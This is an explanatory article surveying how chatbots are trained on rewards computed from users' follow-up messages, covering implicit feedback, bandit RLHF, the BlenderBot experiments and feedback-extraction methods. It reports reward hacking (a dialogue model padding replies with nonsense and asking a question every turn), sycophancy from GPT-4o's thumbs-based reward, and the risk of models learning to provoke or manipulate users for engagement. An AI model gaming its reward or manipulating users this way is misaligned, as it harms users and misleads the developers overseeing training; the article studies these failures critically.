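# Rewards computed from the user's next message in conversational training

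## What does it mean to train a chatbot on the user's next message?

Training a chatbot on the user's next message means treating what a person writes after a reply as evidence of how good that reply was, and adjusting the chatbot to make the kinds of reply people receive well more likely. This evidence comes from ordinary use, so nobody has to fill in a form. The practice predates ChatGPT. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) describes a voice assistant whose developers took an interruption as a sign of dissatisfaction and a rephrased request as a clue to what the user had wanted. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the makers of the coding tool Cursor now turn users' responses into training signals and release a retrained model as often as every five hours.

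Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a vegetarian chickpea stew for four, and it gives a clear, appetising recipe whose third step calls for a litre of chicken stock. The user might reply, "Thanks, that looks great." They might instead point out, "Chicken stock isn't vegetarian", or rephrase the request as "I need a chickpea stew with no meat products in it at all." They might also write nothing.

A trainer who takes the thanks at face value wrongly gives the recipe a good mark. Either the user missed the stock, or saw it and was too polite to say so. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran into both problems with small language models that were retrained every night on lessons from the day's work, chosen partly from the reactions of simulated users. One version of the software that interpreted those reactions counted it as a success when users politely gave up, and three of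 its five test runs collapsed. In another test, the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked. The software read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the lessons it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

The correction is more useful. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, split the content of a user's response into an evaluative part (how well the reply did) and a directive part (how it should have been different). "Chicken stock isn't vegetarian" has both, while a bare thank-you has only the first. The rephrased question falls somewhere in between, because it makes clear that the user is unsatisfied but doesn't identify the mistake. If the chatbot's second attempt is better, though, a trainer can pair the two recipes as a worse and a better answer to much the same question, as Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024)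 point out in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*. They reviewed 223 real conversations by hand and found 101 pieces of feedback. Users repeated or rephrased themselves 37 times, pointed out an error 31 times (18 of them with a correction), asked for clarification 24 times and praised the chatbot 9 times.

Researchers disagree about how to treat a user's silence. The user may have stepped away, or may have given up and gone to a search engine. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried a rule that marks a reply as bad if the user never writes again. Kongsilp's software learns nothing from silence. The method of Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, needs a follow-up message, so it couldn't use about 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations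 in one of their datasets, which ended after a single answer.

Real messages are also seldom as simple as these four. A user might object to the chicken stock, say a spicier stew would be nice, and ask for a wine to go with it, all in one message. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, sort such a message into parts by asking whether every fully acceptable answer to the original request would have the property the user wants. Every vegetarian stew lacks chicken stock, so that part is a correction the model should learn permanently. Only some good stews are spicy, so the spice is a preference the next user may not share. The wine is a new request and gives the model nothing to learn about the recipe.

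### Policies, rewards and bandits

In this section, *x* is the conversation so far, including the user's latest request, *y* is the chatbot's reply, and *m* is the user's next message, which can be silence. In the example, *x* is the request for a stew, *y* is the recipe and *m* is one of the four reactions. Kleine Buening and colleagues split conversation logs into the same triples but write *o* instead of *m*. A conversation with ten replies, each of which got a response, yields ten triples. They overlap because the message used as feedback on one reply is also the latest request in the next triple's *x*.

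A policy is a rule that gives every possible reply *y* to *x* a probability, written π(*y* | *x*). A language model is a policy, and training it means moving probability from some replies to others, for example from stews with chicken stock to stews with vegetable stock. Reinforcement learning does this by trial and reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random, earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and gradually learns to heat the room when it is cold.

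No instrument can measure the quality of a chatbot's reply, so developers base the reward on people's judgments. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. People compare or score samples of its replies. Because training needs far more scores than people could supply, developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score a reply would receive. In the last stage, the chatbot replies to new prompts, the reward model scores the replies, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The reward model only approximates what people want, and a chatbot optimised too strongly for its scores ends up producing bad replies that score highly, a failure known as reward hacking.

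In its usual form, RLHF is a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler's choice of machine affects the payout but not which machines are available next. In a contextual bandit, the best choice also depends on the situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, gives the example of a website choosing an advert. How well the advert does depends on the page the visitor is reading, but the advert does not determine which page comes up next. Similarly, the prompts in RLHF come from a fixed collection, and the reply does not influence the next prompt. Each episode consists of one prompt and one reply. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the whole reply, however long, counts as a single action with a single reward. We can call this set-up "bandit RLHF": each reply is scored on its own,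 usually based on paid raters' judgments.

Most RLHF methods treat a conversation as a bandit problem, which assumes that the chatbot's reply doesn't affect what comes next, even though it affects what the user writes. According to *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), the simplest way to do this is to train on the last reply of a conversation and treat everything before it as context. The paper attributes language models' trouble with planning over long conversations to this approach.

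### Three ways to score the same reply

The source of the reward can change while most of the training setup stays the same. In bandit RLHF, a rater who will never cook the stew reads the request and the recipe, perhaps alongside another recipe, and judges the response by written guidelines. The user's next message, *m*, is not used. A careful rater notices the chicken stock and marks the recipe down, but a hurried rater may miss it.

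When developers score a reply using the user's next message, the reward is a function of *x*, *y* and *m* together, so the reply with the chicken stock gets a high reward if the user answers "Thanks, that looks great." Any training signal that developers compute from how the user responds is a user-reaction reward. It is a one-turn reward if it credits each reply only with the reaction directly after it. However, *m* exists only for the reply the user saw. To score a reply that nobody has read, developers need a reward model that predicts from *x* and *y* alone how a user would react. Pang and colleagues built such models from the logs of BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta, and used them to choose among 20 candidate replies at a time.

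The third arrangement, multi-turn optimisation, credits a reply with the rewards from all later turns. Suppose the user says thanks, cooks the stew, and comes back an hour later to complain because a guest has read the label on the stock. That complaint also counts against the recipe. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) is aimed at chatbots whose success shows only at the end, when a support problem is solved or a customer buys something. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses judgements that compare entire conversations, because the effect of a single reply may not be clear immediately.

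The second and third arrangements are easy to confuse because "single-turn" can describe either the training software or the reward. Jiang and colleagues use ordinary single-turn software, which handles one reply at a time, but their reward model predicts the total reward from the rest of the conversation. They prove that if a new policy scores at least as well as the old one on an accurate version of that prediction, at every point in a conversation, it also does at least as well over the whole conversation. Their system is therefore effectively multi-turn optimisation, because whether a reward is single-turn depends on which events are used to compute it.

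### Next messages, thumbs and hearts

Implicit feedback is evidence of how satisfied the user is, found in ordinary behaviour such as rephrasing a question or leaving. Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement, such as pressing a thumbs-up button. A message like "that's wrong" is hard to classify because it is a deliberate judgement made in ordinary conversation. A workable test is whether the user gave a rating or just kept talking, which makes even a blunt complaint in the chat implicit. Researchers don't use the terms consistently. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call thanks and corrections "explicit" cues, while Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use the same categories but call them "implicit". Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's assistant on heart emoji that users attached to its replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they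 call the hearts implicit too, although a heart is effectively a rating.

The signal a reward is computed from matters more than the reward's name, and studies often use several signals at once. Han and colleagues list thumbs, the tone of the follow-up message, whether the user continues and whether the user returns the next day as candidate signals. Other developers track how often users ask for a regenerated reply, or whether they copy the text. Cursor's team tracks dissatisfied follow-up messages and whether the code its agent wrote stays in the user's project. The best-known failure in this area involved a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which OpenAI added to its April 2025 update of GPT-4o. OpenAI later conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

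Findings about thumbs and hearts only partly apply to next messages. All of these signals depend on what the user thinks of the reply, so anything that fools the user can corrupt them. But they differ in how common they are and how much information they contain. Hearts appeared on about 0.1% of the messages Han and colleagues studied, and a heart doesn't show what was good about the reply. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a click or a copy also requires the user both to like the reply and to bother to act. A missing heart is therefore weak evidence that the user disliked the reply. Next messages are more common because people write them for their own purposes, usually to get the help they came for.

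### Why developers want it

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that developers get more next messages as people use a chatbot more, but have to spend more on labelling to get more paid judgements. The share of next messages that counts as feedback depends on the definition. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and found that 82% expressed no feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Jin and colleagues classified messages from the same collection and found that about 43% of those after the opening request were new attempts at something the user had already asked for. Much of the gap probably arises because they counted any refinement of a prompt as another attempt. Even the lower figure amounts to a great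 deal of free criticism for a service that handles millions of conversations, though developers still have to pay for the computing needed to read and filter it.

The signal also comes from the people the chatbot is for. Han and colleagues' main complaint about standard RLHF is that raters follow guidelines someone else wrote and may not share everyday users' priorities. Simulated users can't fully replace real ones either. Jackson and colleagues remark that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Drawing on a wider range of users also seems to help. When Peng and colleagues trained reward models on equal amounts of data, the models with data from ten times as many users did consistently better.

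This kind of reward depends on how the user reacts, so a model can raise its score by writing a better reply or by getting a better reaction in some other way. The score looks the same either way, and a model trained to increase it may learn to manipulate the user.

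## What did the BlenderBot experiments show?

The BlenderBot experiments showed that developers could improve a chatbot using only the messages its users wrote anyway, but the result depended heavily on what they looked for in those messages. When researchers from Meta and New York University picked replies that users seemed likely to answer at length or with joy, outside judges preferred them to the original chatbot's replies. The judges saw no improvement when the researchers picked replies that users seemed likely to answer at all, and more of those replies were controversial. The work, from 2022 and 2023, used a model that is tiny by today's standards. It grew out of earlier research that began without human users.

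### Learning from a teacher's answer

In *Dialog-based Language Learning*, Weston (2016) tested whether a program could learn to answer questions from its conversation partner's next message. The program read very short stories about people moving between rooms and answered questions such as where Mary was. A simulated teacher then gave a scripted reply, such as that the answer was wrong and Mary was in the kitchen. The answers in the training data came from a fixed policy that was right 50%, 10% or 1% of the time.

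Weston's main method, forward prediction, needs no reward. During training, the model predicts the teacher's next line from the story, the question and the answer. Weston then removed the part of the network that predicted the teacher's line and used the rest to answer new questions. When the teacher gave corrections but no rewards, this model answered at least 98% of the test questions correctly. A model that imitated only rewarded answers had nothing to imitate and stayed below 30%. Weston's explanation is that a model can't predict whether the teacher will say "right" or "wrong" unless it has worked out the right answer.

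This setting was favorable because the teacher always knew the answer and never thanked the program for a mistake, and because the wrong answers were spread evenly over the possibilities. In a version where the teacher said only whether an answer was right, Weston made about half of the wrong answers the same word, and accuracy fell from 93% to 68%. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) extended forward prediction to a model that kept learning as it talked. The mix of feedback mattered there too, and the researchers balanced the kinds of teacher response so that one kind didn't dominate the training.

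Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, replaced the scripted teacher with crowdworkers, who made small talk with a chatbot. After each message, a classifier estimated how satisfied the worker was. If the estimate was high, the software saved the worker's message as an example for the chatbot to imitate. If it was low, the chatbot apologised, asked what it should have said, and saved the answer. Hancock and colleagues tested the chatbot by having it pick the real human response from 20 options. With 20,000 ordinary training examples, the saved messages raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%. With 131,000 examples, the gain was much smaller, from 44.7% to 46.3%.

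After training on only 1,000 rated examples, the classifier scored 0.84 on a measure that combines missed complaints and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. A method that assumed a mistake whenever the chatbot was unsure what to say scored 0.56. Hancock and colleagues had left out replies rated 2 out of 5, so the examples were more clear-cut than real logs would be. They pointed out that it is hard to tell from a reply alone whether it will satisfy someone, and much easier once that person has answered.

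They also tried training the chatbot to imitate its own replies whenever the worker seemed satisfied, but accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%. The test favours replies that sound like a human's, so it doesn't directly measure quality, but a reply evidently wasn't worth imitating just because the worker seemed satisfied with it.

### The first rewards from users' reactions

*HappyBot* (Shin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used reinforcement learning to favour replies that were expected to put the user in a good mood. Its reward, an early one-turn reward, was the predicted sentiment of the user's next message. The prediction was right about 71% of the time, compared with about 91% for the classifier that labelled the sentiment of existing text.

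In one example, a speaker describes freezing when it was their turn on a roller coaster. The ordinary model replied that this sounded fun, while the reward-trained model guessed that the speaker had been scared. Crowdworkers who read replies to 50 conversations gave the reward-trained model 3.33 out of 5 for empathy and the ordinary model 3.01. A model rewarded for the cheerfulness of its own replies got 3.18, so predicting the user's mood seems to have helped. However, all the conversations came from existing collections, and no user talked to the trained model.

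Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, did use live conversations. They put more than 40 chatbots online and computed rewards from people's replies, including sentiment, length and the number of times people typed "ha". They also rewarded long conversations and questions from the chatbot. The training optimised rewards over multiple turns, with more distant rewards counting for less. The model was trained offline on stored conversations, so the researchers could inspect it before anyone talked to it.

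The reward was easy to exploit. One model trained without a penalty for drifting from ordinary language asked a question every turn and padded each reply to the maximum length with nonsense such as "where did you say to me?" Models trained with the penalty became polite and cheerful.

In a second study, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) trained models on about 45,000 exchanges and had 80 crowdworkers talk to them. The models trained with the penalty drew more laughter and positive sentiment than the language model they had started from, but the crowdworkers rated them lower. The best of them scored a total of 12.2 on five seven-point scales, compared with 16.0 for the original. The trained models repeated themselves more, and Jaques and colleagues suspected that the small dataset had pushed them towards a narrow set of conversations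 that had earned high rewards. They also found that sentiment was higher for replies that users had upvoted, but conversation length wasn't.

### BlenderBot goes public

In August 2022 Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that could search the internet and remember earlier parts of a conversation. The largest version had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the smallest had 3 billion. Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and after a thumbs-down they could choose a reason and sometimes explain what the chatbot should have done. Meta planned to retrain the model in large batches, so it didn't learn while people were talking to it.

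*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), one of two companion studies that prepared for this work, compared several kinds of feedback from crowdworkers. The most useful kind identified which part of the system had failed, such as the search query or the final wording. Shuster and colleagues report that training on this feedback raised the share of good replies from BlenderBot 2, the previous version, from 33.2% to 42.0%. Training on written comments raised it to 37.0%, and training on good-or-bad judgements raised it to between 36.1% and 37.8%, depending on the method.

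The other study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), dealt with trolls. Shuster and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages. When half of the people labelling the messages were trolls who gave wrong labels, the classifier's error rate rose from 4% to 31%. Because people who troll once tend to do it again, the researchers also judged labels by the record of the person who gave them. The best such filter brought the error rate down to 12%.

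In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) classified about 30% of BlenderBot's public users as adversarial or toxic. They released more than 353,000 of the conversations to other researchers and introduced a new model, BlenderBot 3x. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of its replies as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. Xu and colleagues trained the new model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and crowdworkers' labels, so its success is not evidence that learning from users' next messages works.

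Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were noisy, and crowdworkers considered 53% of the chatbot replies that users had flagged as nonsensical to be good. The ratings were also scarce. In the conversations Xu and colleagues analysed, users rated fewer than 5% of the chatbot's messages. Users still responded to most of the unrated messages, and Pang and colleagues set out to use those responses.

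### From next messages to a score

Pang and colleagues worked with 3.1 million BlenderBot replies from August 2022 to January 2023. They started by marking each reply as good (1) or bad (0) according to a simple rule about the next message, and they tried several rules:

- **Replied:** the user wrote another message.
- **Length:** the next message had at least 20 words, or in a looser version at least 5.
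- **Sentiment:** the next message was positive, or in a looser version positive or neutral, and had at least 5 words.
- **Joy:** the next message sounded joyful and had at least 5 words.

Existing classifiers supplied the sentiment and emotion labels. The five-word minimum was used because these classifiers performed poorly on very short messages and because a very short answer may mean the user has lost interest.

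The vegetarian stew example shows how crude these rules are. "Thanks, that looks great" is four words, so it counts as bad under every rule except "replied". The frustrated request for "a chickpea stew with no meat products in it at all" passes the five-word rule, and a long enough complaint would pass the 20-word rule too. Pang and colleagues acknowledged that a long message might be a tirade. They treated all the rules as rough proxies and studied what happens when a developer optimises for them.

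The next step was to train a reward model for each rule. Its job was to estimate

*r*(*x*, *y*) = P(*f*(*m*) = 1 | *x*, *y*),

where *f* is the rule and *x*, *y* and *m* are again the conversation, the reply and the next message. The researchers used *m* only to create the training labels, which made the task hard. On test sets with equal numbers of good and bad replies, where guessing would score 50%, accuracy ranged from 60% for the looser sentiment rule to 76% for the 20-word rule.

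Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many more messages or words the user would write in the conversation. Accuracy stayed below 60%, so they dropped those signals and tested only one-turn rewards.

Finally, they had the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot write 20 candidate replies and picked the one that the reward model scored highest, leaving BlenderBot unchanged. They repeated this for each rule and added a control in which they picked the reply to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability.

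### Results for each signal

Five crowdworkers compared each chosen reply with BlenderBot's ordinary one, looking for replies that were sensible, engaging and friendly. The "lead" in the table is the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost. The other columns give the percentage of replies with each property, as labelled by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model.

| How the reply was chosen | Lead over baseline | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
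|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline BlenderBot | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Most probable reply (control) | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% | 43.0% |
| Replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Next message of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Next message of 5 words or more | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| Positive or neutral, 5 words or more | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| Positive, 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
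| Joyful, 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

The 20-word rule did best. The judges preferred its reply in 43% of comparisons and the baseline's in 31%, and called the rest a tie. Both it and the joy rule beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin at the 5% level, but the difference between the two rules is too small to say which is better.

The leads are probably somewhat inflated. The team began with 100 comparisons per signal and added another 100 only where the new replies were far enough ahead, which favours signals that did well by chance in the first round. Some of the benefit may also have come from choosing among 20 replies by any sensible criterion. Against the control, the 20-word rule won 37.0% to 29.5% and the joy rule only 33.0% to 29.0%.

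Still, these gains came from free data and mediocre predictions, and filtering out bad replies might have increased them. When the researchers excluded comparisons in which GPT-3.5 had flagged the new reply as off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, the leads grew to about 16 points for the 20-word rule and 17 for the joy rule. They didn't exclude the baseline's bad replies in the same way, so these figures overstate what a filter would achieve.

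The "replied" rule produced no improvement. BlenderBot's ordinary replies already averaged 0.957 out of 1 on that reward model, so its scores barely distinguished good replies from dull ones. "Replied" is the rule closest to what companies have since optimised in social chatbots, such as Chai's engagement labels and Meta's estimate of the chance that a user continues the conversation.

All the rules produced more replies that sought information, usually by asking a question. Questions are an easy way to get an answer, and the model in Jaques and colleagues' first study asked one every turn. But the control also asked more questions than the baseline, so the user signals explain only part of the increase.

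### Did provocation draw answers?

The share of controversial replies rose from 17.0% to 24.5% with the "replied" rule and fell to 8.5% with the joy rule. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial replies scored well under "replied" because they provoke people to reply. They offer a similar explanation for the unfriendly replies under "replied" and the 20-word rule: an antagonised user may feel compelled to respond.

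This is a conjecture, because no user ever received the new replies and the experiment couldn't show whether people answered them more often. Xu and colleagues' figures suggest another possible explanation. Adversarial conversations with the public BlenderBot averaged about 25 messages, compared with 22 for ordinary ones. Crowdworkers also judged 2.4% of the chatbot's replies inappropriate in adversarial conversations, compared with 0.6% in ordinary ones. A reward model trained on these logs might link offensive replies with continued conversation simply because trolls elicited such replies and stayed longer, even if the replies didn't provoke anyone.

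The size of the effect is uncertain too. The percentages come from 200 replies per signal, so the rise in unfriendly replies from 9.0% to 12.5% amounts to seven replies and could easily be chance. The drop in controversial replies under the joy rule, from 34 to 17, is more convincing. The results for length only partly fit the provocation explanation, because the 20-word rule didn't increase controversial replies.

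GPT-3.5's labels add further doubt. They matched the researchers' judgements more than 90% of the time, but only around 9% of replies are unfriendly, so a labeller that never called anything unfriendly would do about as well. On the harder question of which of two replies was better, GPT-3.5 agreed with the researchers only 64.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the crowdworkers, which is why the team relied on crowdworkers for the main comparison.

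The method also limited the harm the reward model could do. Every reply came from 20 that the unchanged BlenderBot had written, so the reward model could favour the more provocative ones but couldn't lead BlenderBot to provoke in new ways. Reinforcement learning can do that by changing the model itself, and Pang and colleagues warned that it might need safeguards because their reward models were imperfect.

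They also ran only one round of training. They suggested that releasing the improved chatbot and collecting new reactions could correct side effects such as too many questions, since users who found the questions tiresome would presumably show it. Whether this works depends on the signal, because if provoked users do write back, a second round of training on whether the user replied would count their angry answers as successes.

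## How is feedback read from a next message?

Developers can search a next message for telltale words, check whether it repeats an earlier request, use a trained model to estimate the user's satisfaction, or ask a large language model to find and classify the feedback. The later methods handle more varied language and can show what went wrong. In tests on chatbot logs, though, they have missed around half of the complaints that human readers found. No method can determine from the log alone why a user stopped writing.

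### Keywords and similarity

In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) used a rule that needs no extra language model. Their software searches the next message for words on two lists. A negative word such as "incorrect" or "redo" contributes −1, and positive words such as "thanks" or "continue" contribute up to +1. The software also measures how similar in meaning the user's last two messages are, with unrelated messages scoring close to 0. If the similarity is below 0.2, the software shrinks the reward, because a user who has changed the subject may not be commenting on the previous reply. The final reward lies between −1 and 1.

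This rule can misread some messages. "Chicken stock isn't vegetarian" would probably score zero because it contains no obvious complaint word. "Continue" counts as approval, but people also write it when a reply has stopped mid-sentence.

Hao and colleagues used the reward to update a numerical profile of each user, which helps the system decide which remembered preferences to show the chatbot, but not to retrain the chatbot itself. A bad reaction might mean that the system had retrieved the wrong preferences or that the chatbot had made a mistake, so they multiplied each update by a weight. After a strongly negative reaction, the weight was 0.9 if no retrieved preference resembled the request, and 0.2 if a relevant one had been retrieved and the chatbot had presumably failed to use it. After a positive reaction, the weight was 0.6 if the system had retrieved a relevant preference and 0.3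 if not.

Hao and colleagues then replayed stored conversations with altered settings. Removing half the negative words made no difference. Adding unsuitable words to the list more than doubled the size of the average profile and pointed it in an almost unrelated direction. Setting every weight to 1 made the profiles more than five times as large. A language model simulated all the users, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users may enforce their preferences more formulaically than people do.

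### Rephrased requests

People who don't get what they asked for often ask again. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2019) used this habit to correct errors in Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. In one example, Alexa hears "play maj and dragons" and apologises that it can't find the artist. Some customers give up and some ask for pop music instead, but others repeat "play imagine dragons" more clearly. A single retry proves little, but a change that many customers make is probably the right correction.

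The researchers divided three months of anonymised logs into sessions, starting a new one whenever a customer had said nothing for more than 45 seconds. They replaced each request with Alexa's interpretation of it, such as "play the album *Despicable Me*", so that different wordings of the same request counted together. Then they built a Markov chain, a model that records how often each interpretation led to each of the others. A session ended in a failure state if the customer interrupted Alexa, for instance by saying "stop", or left after Alexa had been unable to handle the request, and in a success state otherwise.

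For an original request *s* and a possible replacement *t*, the score is

Φ(*t*) = P(success | *t*) × Σₙ Pₙ(*t* | *s*),

where Pₙ(*t* | *s*) is the probability of getting from *s* to *t* in exactly *n* steps. The score is the probability that a customer who starts with *s* ends the session successfully with *t*. If some other request has a higher score than *s* itself, Alexa substitutes it without asking the customer.

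Annotators checked 5,679 of these substitutions and found 93.4% of them accurate. A neural network trained on pairs of failed and successful phrasings reached 55.2% accuracy on the same requests. In a live test, the substitutions reduced the rate of faulty interactions by more than 30%. Some of the remaining errors arose when customers changed their minds and the system treated the new request as a rephrasing of the old one. For example, it learned to replace "play carter five by lil wayne" with "carter four", apparently because people who couldn't get the first album had settled for the second.

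Using the system also changes the data it learns from. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), a later paper from Alexa, points out that once the assistant substitutes requests, customers react to the substitutes. The logs then contain less evidence of how the original requests would have turned out, and errors build up over time.

Chatbot developers can't copy this method directly. Millions of people ask Alexa for the same songs, but few send a chatbot the same long request. With much less repetition to average over, developers usually have to judge each rephrasing on its own.

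### Satisfaction estimators

Developers can also train a model on conversations that already have satisfaction labels, instead of looking for one kind of behaviour. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) describes a typical design, in which BERT, a small language model from 2018, uses the conversation so far and the user's last message to estimate whether the user is satisfied, dissatisfied or neutral.

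High scores on this task can be misleading. *CAUSE*, a study of assistants for tasks such as bookings, notes that most users in the standard test sets are satisfied. A model that called everyone satisfied would usually be right but would miss every complaint. The researchers used language models to write altered versions of the conversations with different levels of satisfaction, to test estimators on a better balance of cases.

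Estimating satisfaction is harder still when the estimator can't see the next message. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested estimators that judged a reply from the conversation, the request and the reply. They compared the estimates with ratings from 90 Chinese-speaking users, who had scored 6,474 replies from 1 to 5 during tasks such as planning trips and gifts. The best estimator scored 0.37 at finding replies rated 3 or lower. Hancock and colleagues' classifier, which could see the next message, scored 0.84 on the same measure. The two tests used very different data, but seeing the next message probably helped.

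The best estimator also used notes on how the same user had rated other conversations. Even a crude method that reused a score from the user's history matched the ratings better than language models given no information about the user. Some people evidently give lower scores than others for similar replies. Users may also differ in how readily they complain in their next messages. If so, a mild objection from someone who rarely complains could mean more than a sharp one from someone who often does.

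### Finding and classifying feedback

A large language model can mark the exact words that contain feedback and classify them by type. Don-Yehiya and colleagues defined five categories of feedback. The counts below come from the 223 conversations they checked by hand, 77 of which contained feedback. The examples continue the vegetarian stew story.

| Category | What the user does | Example | Cases |
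|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Asks for the same thing again | "I need a chickpea stew with no meat products in it at all" | 37 |
| Correction | Points out an error and explains it or how to fix it | "Chicken stock isn't vegetarian, use vegetable stock" | 18 |
| Error without correction | Says only that the reply is wrong | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Request for clarification | Asks for something the reply should have included | "How long does it simmer?" | 24 |
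| Praise | Confirms that the reply was good, or says thanks | "Thanks, that looks great" | 9 |

The first four categories count as negative feedback, although a request for clarification often means the reply was heading in the right direction. Earlier research also had a category for users who ignore an error and carry on, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out. Such messages contain no sign of the error, so an annotator would have to find it in the reply.

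People don't always agree on what counts as feedback. Two annotators who labeled some of the same conversations had a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When both saw feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time.

The researchers then gave the definitions to Mixtral, an open language model, and asked it to copy out any feedback and name its category. Mixtral marked 134 passages, of which 58 were among the 101 that the human annotator had found. Only 38 of those 58 also had the right category. Mixtral never confused praise with criticism, but it also never used the category for errors without a correction.

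Some of the false alarms are debatable. One user told a chatbot that they were interested in how it worked, and after its answer asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral classified this as a request for clarification, while the annotator thought it was a new question.

The definitions were essential. When the researchers left them out and just asked Mixtral to find signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, it marked 693 passages, and none matched the annotator's. It often chose the user's opening request, which can't be feedback because the chatbot hasn't said anything yet. Asking Mixtral to rate its confidence didn't help, because it gave more than 96% of its answers the top score.

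Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the original prompt to extract 173,859 examples from a public collection of a million conversations. If the extractor was as accurate there as in the test, a human annotator would have accepted about 75,000 of them.

Liu and colleagues set a harder test by labelling every user message after the first in each of 109 conversations. With Don-Yehiya and colleagues' prompt, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, found only 27% of the feedback, and 76% of the messages it flagged were feedback. With a new prompt that included worked examples, the model found 36%, but only 61% of the messages it flagged were correct. On a test containing only feedback messages, it found 69% with the new prompt. A developer who tests an extractor only on clear cases will therefore overestimate how well it works on ordinary logs.

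Estimates of how common feedback is depend even more on the definition. Liu and colleagues counted 30 of the 34 second messages they read from WildChat as feedback, and 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Peng and colleagues' classifier found feedback in only 18% of follow-up messages from the same collection. Liu and colleagues' sample was small, but much of the difference probably comes from what they counted as feedback. By their definition, a user who asks a chatbot to label the y-axis of a plot is giving feedback because the first plot didn't fully meet the request, though someone else might see this as an ordinary next step.

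### Rubrics for satisfaction

The five categories cover little of how people show that they are pleased. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to identify this from conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In their method, SPUR, GPT-4 first reads each conversation and its rating and lists up to three ways the user showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It then merges these lists in batches into two short rubrics, which it uses to score conversations that have no rating. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025), which used SPUR to study how well chatbots match their users' expertise, subtracts the dissatisfaction score from the satisfaction score to get a total between −100 and 100.

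A developer can see which rubric items raised or lowered a SPUR score, which is hard with an ordinary classifier. The rubrics still depend on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people who press thumbs-down complain differently from people who never rate anything, the rubrics will miss some of the second group's complaints.

In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted the rubrics to individual messages. They used nine signs of dissatisfaction and nine of satisfaction, the latter including thanks, jokes and sharing personal details. Human annotators classified the dissatisfied messages in a sample and found that users asked for a revision or repeated a request in about 50% of them, pointed out a factual error in 19%, expressed annoyance or other open criticism in 10%, and objected to the style in 7%.

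GPT-4 found at least one of the 18 signs in about 12.8% of the 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one turn. It labeled 27,711 messages as dissatisfied and 8,186 as satisfied. In a check on 50 conversations, it was correct on about 83% of the messages it labeled dissatisfied, but it found only 48% of those the annotators had identified. If these rates hold for the whole collection, the real number of dissatisfied messages is closer to 48,000. It found a larger share of the satisfied messages, about 73%.

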